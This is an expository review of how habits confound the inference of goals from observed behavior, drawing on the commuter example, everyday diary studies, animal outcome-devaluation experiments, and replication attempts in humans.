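# Habitual behavior as a confound when goals are inferred from observed action

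## Why a repeated action need not show what a person wants

People often infer what someone wants from what that person does. This usually works, but it can fail when the action is a habit, because a habit can continue after the person has stopped wanting its result, or after a better way of getting that result has appeared. The problem arises in psychology, economics and machine learning when researchers infer goals from behavior.

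A commuter has driven the same way home from work for years. The city opens a shortcut that takes ten minutes off the trip, but the commuter keeps to the old route. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, used a driver in this position for experiments on how observers predict and explain behavior. An observer could explain the commuter's choice of route in several ways. The commuter may like the old street, may not have heard about the shortcut, or may have another reason to pass that way, such as stopping at a pharmacy or visiting a parent. They may also be driving the old route out of habit, without thinking about which way to go.

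These explanations all look the same to an observer, but the difference matters when someone has to act on them. Suppose a colleague offers the commuter a lift. If the commuter likes the old street, the colleague should take it. If the commuter has never heard of the shortcut, the colleague should use it and mention it. If the commuter needs the pharmacy, the colleague should go the old way and stop there. A commuter who drives the old route only from habit would probably be glad to take the shortcut and save ten minutes.

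### Outcome, preference, goal-directed action and habit

An **outcome** is the result of an action, such as food, money or arriving home. A **preference** is how much an agent (the person, animal or machine that acts) currently values an outcome or activity, whether or not the agent acts on that value. A **goal-directed action** is one an agent performs because it expects an outcome it currently values. A **habit** is a learned action that a familiar situation triggers regardless of how much the agent currently values its outcome.

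The word "now" matters in the definition of preference. The commuter may have picked the old route because it was the shortest at the time, but that reason explains only the earlier choice. Since the shortcut opened, taking the old route has meant arriving home ten minutes later than necessary. A commuter whose driving was goal-directed would weigh the delay and switch, unless something else about the old street made up for it, whereas a commuter driving from habit does not weigh it. Experimenters test for this insensitivity by making an outcome less desirable after training and checking whether the action declines, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

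Some psychologists use the word "habit" for the process behind an action rather than the action itself. In *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) use it for a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, through an association the person has learned by consistent repetition. They call the resulting action "habitual behaviour". On their account, a stronger impulse can override this one, so a person can have a habit without always acting on it.

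Starting an action is distinct from carrying it out, and either can be habitual. Someone may decide to take a shower and then wash in the usual order without thinking, or may get into the shower on waking without deciding to and then pay attention to how they wash. A commuter may deliberately decide to go home at five but make each turn out of habit, and so may want to be home without wanting to be on a particular street along the way.

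Habits resemble reflexes, skills and compulsions but differ from each. A reflex, such as blinking at a puff of air, needs no learning, whereas a habit forms through repetition. A skill is the ability to do something well, and a good driver can use that ability on any road. A habit ties a particular action to a particular situation, although *Habits: A Repeat Performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) traces habits to the same memory system that supports skilled action. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) defines a compulsion as a repetitive act that a person feels driven to perform even when it may conflict with their goals. A habit can occur without any felt urge, though researchers still disagree about whether compulsions are themselves a kind of habit.

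### Inverse planning, and why habit confounds it

When people interpret each other's behavior, they mostly assume that the other person is following a good plan, given what that person wants and believes. Gershman and colleagues call this the principle of rational action. In inverse planning, an observer works backward from a person's actions to their goals. The observer considers various goals the person might have, asks how a sensible person with each goal would have behaved, and gives more credence to goals that would have led to the observed actions and less to the others. Machine-learning researchers call their form of this inference inverse reinforcement learning. It produces a reward function, a numerical description of how good each situation or action is for the agent.

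A commuter who wanted only to get home quickly would take the shortcut. This commuter does not, so the observer judges that goal less likely and a liking for the old street more likely. The same reasoning can account for ignorance and errands, because the observer can also ask what a sensible person would do if they had not heard of the shortcut, or if they needed to stop at the pharmacy.

A habitual action may not follow from a person's wants and beliefs. A commuter may know about a shortcut, want to be home early, have no errand to run, and still turn left at the lights onto the old street out of habit. Those wants and beliefs give no reason for the turn, so an observer who can explain behavior only by wants and beliefs will have to attribute to the commuter a want or belief they don't have, most obviously a fondness for the old street.

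A confound is a factor that could produce the same observations as the cause a researcher has in mind, so the observations alone cannot show which was responsible. Habit is a confound because it produces the same left turn that a preference would. Watching for longer does not help much by itself, since ten more evenings on the old street add evidence of a liking but also give the habit ten more repetitions. Preference and habit also tend to grow together, because people repeat what they want to do, and what they repeat in a constant setting becomes habitual. Gardner and colleagues describe habit as often a "locked in" response that intention no longer triggers but that still agrees with intention.

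Gershman and colleagues point out that habits take very little mental effort and, in a stable setting, lead toward the most rewarding actions. They fail when the setting changes and the person knows of the change but has not experienced its effects, as when a commuter has read about a new shortcut but has never driven it.

### How much of daily behavior is habitual

An observer could ignore habits if they were rare. The best-known estimate of how common they are comes from *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002). Students at Texas A&M University were given a wristwatch that chimed every hour and filled in a diary at each chime. In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for one day and entered a single activity each time. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and entered everything they were doing. The students also rated how often they had done each activity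 in the past month and how regularly they did it in the same place. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location".

By that rule, habits made up 35% of the activities in the first study and 43% in the second. The researchers had expected the second figure to be higher, because people who are allowed to name only one activity will probably name the one that needs their attention. In the second study, habits made up 88% of washing, dressing and similar activities, 58% of driving and other travel, and 32% of school work. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, put the overall figure at about 45%, based on diaries from students and people in the wider community.

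The counting rule would also wrongly attribute a habit to a commuter who thinks about it each morning and picks the same café because the coffee is best there. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment*, a guide to research on exercise, similarly notes that a person may be acting quite consciously and merely doing so under the same conditions each time.

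Wood and colleagues had evidence that their rule picked out more than regular choices, because they had also asked the students what they were thinking about. In the second study, students were thinking about something else during 51% of their habits and about the activity itself during 44% (the coders could not classify the rest). For other activities, the figures were 36% and 60%. Habits might simply be easier activities, so the researchers also looked at only driving and watching television, which students did habitually about half the time. Students were thinking about something else in 64% of the habitual cases and 46% of the others.

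On five-point scales, the students rated habits about 0.7 of a point less important to their personal goals than other activities, and about 0.4 of a point less revealing of the kind of person they were. But they were almost as likely to say that they did habitual things because of something about themselves, such as liking to do them. That gap was under a tenth of a point and only marginally significant. The students therefore seemed to consider their habits a poor guide to their goals, though not clearly a poor guide to what they liked.

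In a more recent study, *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether they were acting automatically, sending six phone prompts a day for a week to 105 adults in Britain and Australia. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same data, describes the procedure. Participants had 30 minutes to answer each prompt and submitted 3,755 reports. They wrote down what they had been doing and then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the decision to do it was something "I did automatically" and "I did without thinking". The 2025 study also asked whether they had carried out the activity automatically and whether it agreed with their intentions.

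Habit started 65% of the actions and helped to carry out 88% of them, and 76% matched the person's intentions. The 88% is a broad count because it includes any action that ran "at least partly on autopilot", in the words of BBC Science Focus' *Your brain runs on autopilot most of the time*, such as that of a jogger who watches carefully for the next turn but gives no thought to each stride. The 65% matters more to an observer because it concerns which action a person took, not how they performed it.

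Habitual actions matched people's intentions more often than not. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of all the actions were both started by habit and in line with the person's intentions, which is about seven in ten of those that habit started. Rebar's *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (2025) reports that people intended 67% of the actions they either started or performed out of habit. Young's *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (2025) reports that about one action in six ran on habit from start to finish without matching any goal. These actions were not all unwelcome. For example, someone who picks up a guitar without having planned to may enjoy playing it very much.

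Both studies rely on self-report, which is awkward for behavior that people do not think about, because asking someone whether they acted automatically makes them reflect on the act. People also tend to attribute their habits to other causes. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports experiments in which habit predicted helping and coffee drinking at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants' explanations favored the inner states. The 76% for intended actions may therefore be too high. The 65% is also uncertain, because the average habit rating was 4.3 on the seven-point scale, close to the middle, and the researchers sorted the ratings into yes or no, according to the online magazine Silicon Canals. A slightly different dividing line could have changed the result noticeably.

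Wood and colleagues counted repetition in a constant place, while Rebar and colleagues measured automaticity, which can have sources other than repetition, so the rise from 43% to 65% does not mean that life has become more habitual. Neither study tested whether people would have acted differently had the outcome lost its value, which is what separates a goal-directed action from a habit. Still, the estimates make it likely that anyone who infers what people want from their everyday behavior is observing habits much of the time.

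### Two ways to misread the commuter

An observer can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose a commuter keeps taking an old street out of habit. A colleague who gives the commuter a ride home every evening might conclude that the commuter loves that street and take it out of kindness, which adds ten minutes to the trip for both of them. The commuter may not even object, because the route is familiar.

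An observer can also mistake a preference for a habit. Suppose a retired man walks to the same café every morning for the company. His daughter thinks it is only a routine, so she buys him a coffee machine to let him stay in when it rains. Guarding against either error makes the other more likely, because an observer who more readily attributes actions to habit will also dismiss more real preferences.

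On Rebar's figures, an observer who assumed every habitual action was unintended would be wrong roughly twice as often as one who assumed every such action was intended. But those figures average over ordinary weeks, when most people's circumstances presumably changed little. They are a poor guide to the weeks after a shortcut opens, when people have a new reason to prefer something other than what they do by habit.

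## The outcome-devaluation test in animals

When a shortcut opens, an observer can see whether a commuter's driving depends on what it achieves, but such chances are rare. Experimenters create them deliberately in rats and mice with outcome devaluation, which is still the main way to identify a habit in animals.

An action is goal-directed only if the animal knows what outcome it produces and performs it according to that outcome's current value. Watching a rat press a lever for food does not show whether either condition holds. The rat may expect food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from the early twentieth century, explains pressing without any expectation. On this theory, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response that came just before the reward, and the situation alone then triggers the response. Psychologists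 now use this connection to explain habits, and add a connection between the action and its outcome to explain goal-directed actions.

### How the test works

The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for a distinctive food, such as grain pellets or sugar water. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter then makes that food less desirable, either by letting the rat eat some and injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it sick and gives it an aversion to the taste, or by letting it eat its fill of the food just before the test. Finally, the experimenter brings back the lever and counts the presses without supplying any food. Psychologists call this last step an extinction test because "extinction" is their term for the fading of a learned action when it stops producing a reward.

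Removing the lever during devaluation prevents the rat from learning anything new about pressing. A rat that fell ill soon after pressing might later avoid the lever because of the illness, regardless of how it valued the food. Withholding the food during the test also prevents new learning. If presses brought pellets that now disgusted the rat, it would soon press less even if it had started out of pure habit. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned at different times, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

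A rat that has been sick, or is full, might also press less because it is sluggish. To control for sluggishness after illness, experimenters often give another group of rats the same food and injections on separate days, so that these rats do not connect the two. To control for fullness, they can feed the animal something else on another day. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained each mouse to earn either a chocolate or a vanilla drink. The mouse could drink its own flavor for 45 minutes before one test and the other flavor before another. A mouse that was merely full would press less in both tests, while a mouse that was working for its flavor would press less only after filling up on that flavor.

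Experimenters also check that the food has lost its appeal. They may offer it directly, or let the rat earn it again after the extinction test. If a rat presses steadily during the test but stops once pressing delivers pellets again, it did not want the pellets even while it was pressing.

### The experiments of Adams and Dickinson

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a stricter control than separate injection days. During training, hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another whether they pressed or not. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The researchers then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food.

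All the rats had therefore eaten both foods, fallen ill and come to dislike one of them. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction than the control rats. When the researchers later made the lever deliver food again, they confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker dislike among the control rats could not explain the result. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced. If food had only strengthened the press during training, giving the rats an aversion to it afterwards, away from the lever, would not have changed how much they pressed.

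Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, then varied the amount of training. Rats with limited training pressed less after devaluation, but rats with extended training did not. Overtraining, or practice that continues long after an animal has learned an action, seemed to have made pressing a habit. Later experimenters have produced the same insensitivity to devaluation in rats after about 360 rewarded presses.

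Manusky and colleagues found this pattern in 27 mice. All the mice learned to press for their drink, and then some trained for two days on the final schedule and others for seven. In the test, the two-day mice pressed much less after filling up on their own flavor than after filling up on the other. The seven-day mice pressed about equally on both days. (Experimenters have had more trouble producing this change in people.)

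### When an animal must taste the food again

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. The rats later pressed less only if the experimenters had let them taste the sugar water again between the illness and the test. On the researchers' account, the illness links the taste to feeling sick, but the rat learns that sugar water has become disgusting only by drinking it again, a process they call incentive learning.

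Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was paired with illness just once, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, although they had not tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues trace the disagreement to the equipment. In their boxes, a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the rat's last action before reaching the food. Balleine and colleagues had found that panel pushing, like the actions of Rescorla's rats, fell after illness even when the rats had not tasted the food again. They suspected that the action closest to the food responds directly to the food's new value, while earlier actions change only after incentive learning.

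They tested this by training 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order, which was reversed for half the rats. The rats practiced for water and then had one session in which the sequence earned sugar water. Half received the injection immediately after that session and half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar water. In extinction the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and left the second unchanged.

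The first action did depend on how much the rats liked sugar water, but they had not yet found out that they disliked it. An experimenter who measured only that action, and did not let the rats taste the sugar water again, would have called it a habit. The experiment also shows why the test has to withhold the food. When the researchers later let the rats earn sugar water, both actions soon declined in the rats that had become ill immediately, and the difference between the two actions disappeared.

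### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation lowers the value of the food without changing the link between pressing and food. A second test, contingency degradation, breaks that link instead. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the probability of food was 0.05 whether or not the rat pressed. A rat that presses because it expects pressing to produce food should then slow down, while a rat that presses from habit should carry on.

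Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version in which the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. The mice with seven days of training pressed more than the mice with two days and so received fewer drinks. They also pressed more in a short test the next day, when no drinks were available.

Unlike devaluation, this procedure requires the animal to learn something new about the action. A slow learner could therefore keep pressing for a while without having a habit, so experimenters often use both tests on the same animals.

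### What turns an action into a habit

Adams's result suggests that enough repetition will make any action a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla challenged this in 1985 with rats that still pressed less for a devalued food after extensive training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, a 2017 study of rats, devaluation had no effect on pressing after two or eight sessions, reduced it after 16, and again had no effect after 31. Two sessions are hardly enough repetition to form a habit. More likely, the rats had not yet learned what that particular lever did, since they preferred it to an unfamiliar one only later in training.

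The schedule of rewards also affects whether a habit forms. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, the first press after some time has passed earns a reward, so pressing faster gains little. *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* reports that mice formed habits on an interval schedule and stayed goal-directed on a ratio schedule.

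Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson, in *A theory of actions and habits*, explain this by the correlation between how fast the animal presses and how often it is fed. On a ratio schedule the animal can notice that more pressing brings more food, but on an interval schedule that relationship is much weaker. The same idea could explain overtraining, because a well-practiced rat presses at a steady rate and rarely experiences what happens when it speeds up or slows down.

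Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. They trained rats on interval schedules, with a strong correlation between pressing and reward for some and a weak one for others. Regardless of the correlation, the rats were goal-directed when rewards were frequent and looked habitual when rewards were sparse. With extensive training, the rats became goal-directed, the opposite of what Adams had found.

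A ratio schedule does not guarantee goal-directed action either. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017) trained rats on a ratio schedule, with a reward after every fifth press, but kept the lever out of the box between trials. Rats working for sugar water were insensitive to devaluation by the fifth session of this training, whereas rats on the same ratio with the lever always present were goal-directed. The researchers concluded that the lever's arrival was a conspicuous cue and that such cues help habits form.

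Whether a habit forms may depend more on how predictably a reward follows a cue than on the schedule. Thrailkill and colleagues (2018) rewarded rats for pressing during a 30-second tone, but about half the tones passed without a reward. Even after 66 sessions and more than a thousand rewarded presses, the rats pressed less when the researchers devalued the food. The researchers then compared rats that could earn food during every tone with rats that could earn it during only half, keeping the number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit.

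The researchers propose that animals stop attending to an action once its result is certain, and that actions they don't attend to become habits. *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study of rats with two levers, likewise found that pressing became goal-directed when a cue no longer reliably predicted food. But when Thrailkill and colleagues used the arrival of the lever as the cue instead of a tone, the rats formed habits whether or not food was certain.

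Having two actions with different outcomes also seems to protect goal-directed control. Colwill and Rescorla's rats had more than one action available. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson later found that rats with two levers, each delivering a different food, stayed goal-directed after training that produced a habit in rats with one lever. The single-lever rats also received the second food, but without working for it, so the variety of foods does not explain the difference. A rat that moves between two levers continues to experience what happens when it stops pressing one of them, which would preserve the correlation that Perez and Dickinson consider important.

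Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, asked whether the rat itself has to choose between the levers. They inserted one lever at a time, for five minutes each. One lever earned pellets and the other vanilla-flavored sugar water. A reward became available every 15 seconds on average for 12 rats, and every 90 seconds on average for another 12. After 15 sessions, the researchers gave each rat an aversion to one of its two foods. The rats with sparse rewards then pressed less for the food they now disliked, while the rats with frequent rewards showed no clear difference.

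This appears to contradict Garr and colleagues, whose rats looked habitual when rewards were sparse. But Hu and colleagues' two groups also earned different totals, about 1,400 rewards on the frequent schedule and 470 on the sparse one. When the researchers reversed these totals in a second experiment, devaluation reduced pressing in both groups. Frequent rewards had therefore produced a habit only when the rats earned many of them, and 1,400 sparse rewards had not produced one. The contrast in the first experiment is also uncertain, because devaluation had a clear effect only in the sparse group, but the difference between the two groups' effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

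Hu and colleagues suggest that rats learn more slowly what an action produces when rewards are sparse. Such rats would be insensitive to devaluation early in training and become sensitive once they had learned the link. This would reconcile their results with those of Garr and colleagues and fit the rats that were insensitive after two sessions but not after 16. It also means that the number of repetitions is a poor measure of habit. Manusky and colleagues' mice formed habits in seven days, while Hu and colleagues' sparsely rewarded rats were still goal-directed after 15.

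### Evidence from the brain

If habits and goal-directed actions depend on different connections, interfering with part of the brain might remove one kind of behavior and spare the other. Studies of rats have found roughly this pattern. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, deep in the brain, leaves rats insensitive to devaluation even after little training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, has a similar effect. Interfering with the neighboring dorsolateral striatum or infralimbic cortex instead lets overtrained rats stay or become goal-directed.

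Manusky and colleagues confirmed part of this in their mice, using a virus to make neurons in the dorsolateral striatum responsive to a drug that quiets them. With those neurons quieted, overtrained mice again pressed less after filling up on their own flavor, and they also adjusted when pressing delayed the drink. The mice had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever did.

Experimenters can also bring that knowledge back without interfering with the brain. In one experiment, an unexpected meal of unrelated pellets just before the test made rats with a lever-pressing habit sensitive to devaluation again. In others, rats that pressed from habit in one box were goal-directed when the experimenters moved them to a different box. A habit may therefore suppress goal-directed control in a particular setting without erasing it.

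The division of habit and goal-directed action between brain regions is less clear than it first appeared. Shipman and colleagues (2018) trained rats extensively on one action and moderately on another. Quieting the infralimbic cortex reduced only the extensively trained action, and quieting the prelimbic cortex reduced only the moderately trained one. Devaluation reduced both actions, so neither was a habit, and the difference between the regions was not one between habit and goal-directed action. The infralimbic cortex may control well-practiced actions whether or not they are habits.

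### Inferring a habit from a missing effect

Experimenters call an action goal-directed if the animal does it less after the outcome loses value, and a habit if it does not. But habit is not the only possible reason for the lack of change. The aversion may be too weak, or an aversion learned in the home cage may not carry over to the test box. Vandaele and colleagues checked for this by offering the food in the test box before the extinction test. Even a real aversion may not reduce the action, though, because the animal also needs incentive learning.

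Experiments on hunger show that the effects of overtraining and incentive learning can be confused. Rats that have learned to press for pellets while hungry do not press less when full unless they have also eaten the pellets while full. After long training, a little experience of eating them while full no longer makes the rats press less when full, which looks like a habit. The cause was the large number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not the amount of pressing. Overtrained rats did press less when full after they were given more experience of eating the pellets in that state.

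Small experiments can also miss a real effect. Vandaele and colleagues first tested 13 rats after six sessions, and the effect of devaluation fell just short of significance. In a second experiment, with five rats working for pellets and five for sugar water, the pellet rats remained sensitive to devaluation by satiety through 43 sessions, while the sugar-water rats did not. Yet neither an aversion to the pellets nor contingency degradation reduced the pellet rats' pressing, so they appeared goal-directed on one test and habitual on the other two.

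A drop in pressing does not rule out habit either. In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues had both levers earn the same pellets and continued the aversion training until the rats refused to eat them. The rats then pressed far less than control rats, but they did not stop. The researchers attribute the remaining presses to habit, since the rats no longer wanted anything the levers had produced. If they are right, a single action can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual, and classifying it as only one of these loses information.

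A direct test of habit would show that a particular cue triggers a particular response, not only that the outcome's value has no effect. *Stimulus control of habits* notes that researchers have not agreed on such a test. The study came close to providing one, because its rats pressed a different lever in response to each of two cues and devaluation did not reduce the pressing. But a rat would also press the matching lever if it used the cue to tell which lever would produce the reward, so the case for habit still depends on devaluation having had no effect.

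## Whether the test finds habits in people

Psychologists first looked for habits in people by copying the devaluation test from the animal laboratory. A person can earn corn chips by pressing a key, much as a rat earns pellets by pressing a lever, and can also say how much they like the chips. But people know they are in an experiment and may press the key for reasons that rats don't have. A 2009 experiment with people reproduced Adams's finding that long practice makes an action insensitive to devaluation. Later attempts to repeat this result have failed, and researchers disagree about whether the participants formed no habits, formed them too quickly for a difference between short and long practice to show, or formed habits that the test could not detect.

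### Chocolate and corn chips

For *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) recruited 32 people who liked chocolate and corn chips and asked them to fast for at least six hours. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and looked at abstract images. One image meant a particular button could earn M&Ms, and another meant a different button could earn Fritos. Participants pressed as often as they liked. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and the next press brought up a picture of the snack. After the session, participants ate the snacks they had earned. The researchers chose this interval schedule because it produces habits faster in animals.

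Half the participants trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other half trained for four sessions a day over three days, six times as much. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on and kept pressing for the other, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both. Liking for the devalued snack had fallen by similar amounts in both groups, so a difference in appetite does not explain the result. The researchers excluded one outlier from the three-day group, leaving a sample of 31, but the result was the same with that person included.

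The scans showed that part of the posterior putamen responded more strongly to the images as training went on. This region corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum in rats, which supports habits. The extinction test was too short to give usable scans, so the researchers could not check whether the region was driving the presses that continued after devaluation.

### Five failures to produce a habit

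In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) compared shorter and longer training in five experiments with 304 participants in total. The last two experiments repeated the snack experiment outside a scanner.

| Participants | Task | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressing a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The researchers disconnected one wrist from the shock |
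| 72 | Pressing a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The researchers removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Pressing a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people | Some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Pressing a key for M&Ms or Fritos | One or three days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Pressing a key for M&Ms or popcorn | One or three days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

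In all five experiments, participants responded less for the devalued outcome than for the other one. In the shock experiment, for example, their avoidance responses fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 points for the other. But longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest to showing this effect, since people with 48 trials per signal adjusted less than people with 4. But people with 96 trials, who should have had the strongest habits, did not differ from those with 4.

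An experiment can miss a real effect, so de Wit and colleagues also compared how likely their results were with and without an effect of training. In each of the last three experiments, the results were about four times as likely if training did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did. The first two experiments were inconclusive on this measure.

In the replications, de Wit and colleagues told participants at the start of each day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. In the original experiment, participants heard this only on the first day. The one-day group therefore took the test the same day, while the three-day group took it two days later and may have forgotten the instruction. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference is minor, but forgetting would explain the 2009 result without any habit.

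Participants kept pressing somewhat for devalued outcomes, particularly in the two snack experiments. This could be habit, but the pressing did not increase with practice. In the popcorn experiment, the three-day group agreed more strongly than the one-day group that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", although the groups' overall ratings of automaticity did not differ significantly. Practice may have made pressing feel a little more automatic without making it harder to stop.

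Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range of 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) adds that laboratories differ from the places where people form everyday habits, and that experimenters pack practice into a few long sessions, although spacing it out would favor habits.

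Contingency degradation, the other standard test for habits in animals, has done no better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports no sign of habit after three days of training. The paper argues that more practice would probably not have helped, because participants' response rates had leveled off after three blocks of trials. On this view, the participants may well have had habits that the test was too insensitive to detect.

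### Whether one day is enough

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack experiment on a larger scale in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. They tested 306 people in five samples, two from Pasadena and one each from Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. The team included all three researchers from the 2009 study and preregistered its main analysis. In every sample, people cut back more on pressing for the snack they had filled up on, and it made no difference whether they had trained for one day or three.

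The researchers then scored each participant on how much more their pressing had fallen for the devalued snack than for the other one. A score near zero meant that devaluation had made no difference. A statistical search for subgroups divided the participants into 212 who had adjusted little or not at all and 94 who had clearly adjusted, so fewer than a third had produced the average effect. The proportions hardly depended on the amount of training. The first group included 101 of the 149 people trained for one day and 111 of the 157 trained for three.

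Pool and colleagues suggest that the task produces habits very quickly. If most people have a habit by the end of the first day, two more days of training cannot add much. In 2023, Rani Gera and colleagues repeated the original experiment inside a scanner. Extra training again made no difference, and most people in both groups failed to adjust. They too concluded that one day had been enough to form a habit.

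Pool and colleagues also tried to explain why the 2009 experiment had come out differently. Among the 199 participants who completed questionnaires, those with little anxiety and worry were sensitive to devaluation after one day of training and less sensitive after three. Those with a lot of anxiety and worry showed no effect of training. Anxious people may avoid brain-scanning studies, so the 2009 sample could have been unusually calm. But the link with anxiety came from an exploratory analysis, and a later experiment did not reproduce it. Gera and colleagues found no training effect inside a scanner, which also counts against the explanation.

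### When people still want the outcome

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that most people had formed a habit in a day. They argue that habits save effort in stable situations but would do harm if they formed almost at once, and that even a quickly formed habit should be stronger after three days than after one. This argument is not decisive, since the number of repetitions predicts habits poorly even in rats. More importantly, they object that many participants may still have wanted the snack.

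Someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms knows they won't have to eat the ones they earn next. They may keep pressing to have some for later, to do well in the experiment, or because they are bored. They may also have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to finish sooner. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention an experiment in which smokers who had smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes because they knew they would want more later. In all these cases, the person presses to get something they value, so the pressing is goal-directed.

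To rule out such motives, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to the participant's payment. The sample was 107 students at the University of Málaga, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, after the exclusion of 16 others who had not learned which image went with which treasure. After training, participants read on the screen that there was a crisis and that one of the two treasures would now reduce their money, so they had no reason to stock up on it for later.

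As in the earlier studies, extra training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. But this time most people adjusted. The search for subgroups classified 71 people as sensitive and 36 as less sensitive, so 34% were apparently habitual, compared with 69% in Pool and colleagues' study. The sensitive group included 31 of the 55 students with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three. If anything, practice had made people more sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because they understood the task better.

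Even the 36 were not really insensitive. Their average score was similar to that of the sensitive groups in the earlier studies. Some of them never pressed for the treasure once it cost money, but they had pressed so little during training that their rate could hardly fall, which left their scores near zero. Pool and colleagues used the same kind of score, so they may have misclassified some of the 212 participants they counted as insensitive.

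Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also compared each person's pressing with how much they said they liked the two outcomes. If a person presses from habit, how much they still like the devalued outcome should not affect their pressing. But the better devaluation had worked on someone, the more that person's pressing changed. The correlation was 0.32 in the new experiment, 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues' data. In the two snack studies, pressing was predicted by whether people had gone off the particular snack, but not by a general loss of hunger.

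These correlations are the best evidence that the earlier studies counted some goal-directed actions as habits, because they come partly from the original data. But they are fairly weak, and as they stand do not show that incomplete devaluation explains the behavior of most insensitive participants. Ratings of liking are imprecise, which would lower the correlations.

The contrast between 34% and 69% is harder to interpret because the new experiment changed the reward from food to money and the devaluation from eating to reading a warning, and had no comparison group that ate snacks. The explicit warning may also have prompted people to think about what they were doing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the experiments in which practice did strengthen habits also used explicit instructions. They claim only that people can override their habits when they can take as long as they like,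 not that their own participants had none.

### How an experimenter mistakes a goal for a habit

An experimenter who runs a devaluation test is also inferring a person's goals. The experimenter assumes that the person no longer wants the snack and concludes that continued pressing for it is a habit. If the person still wants the snack, that conclusion is wrong. The daughter who bought her father a coffee machine made the same mistake when she assumed that he had nothing to gain from going to the café.

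In both Pool and colleagues' study and Gera and colleagues', people on average liked the devalued snack much less after eating it. But the researchers then classified individuals, and an average can fall a long way even if some people's liking hardly changes. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore recommend checking devaluation in each person.

People who misunderstand the instructions can also look habitual. In de Wit and colleagues' coin experiment, six of the 43 participants seemed not to have understood the instructions, and some of these six responded more for coins that lost them points than for coins that earned them points. Excluding the six did not change the result, but a study that counted habitual individuals could easily have included them in the count.

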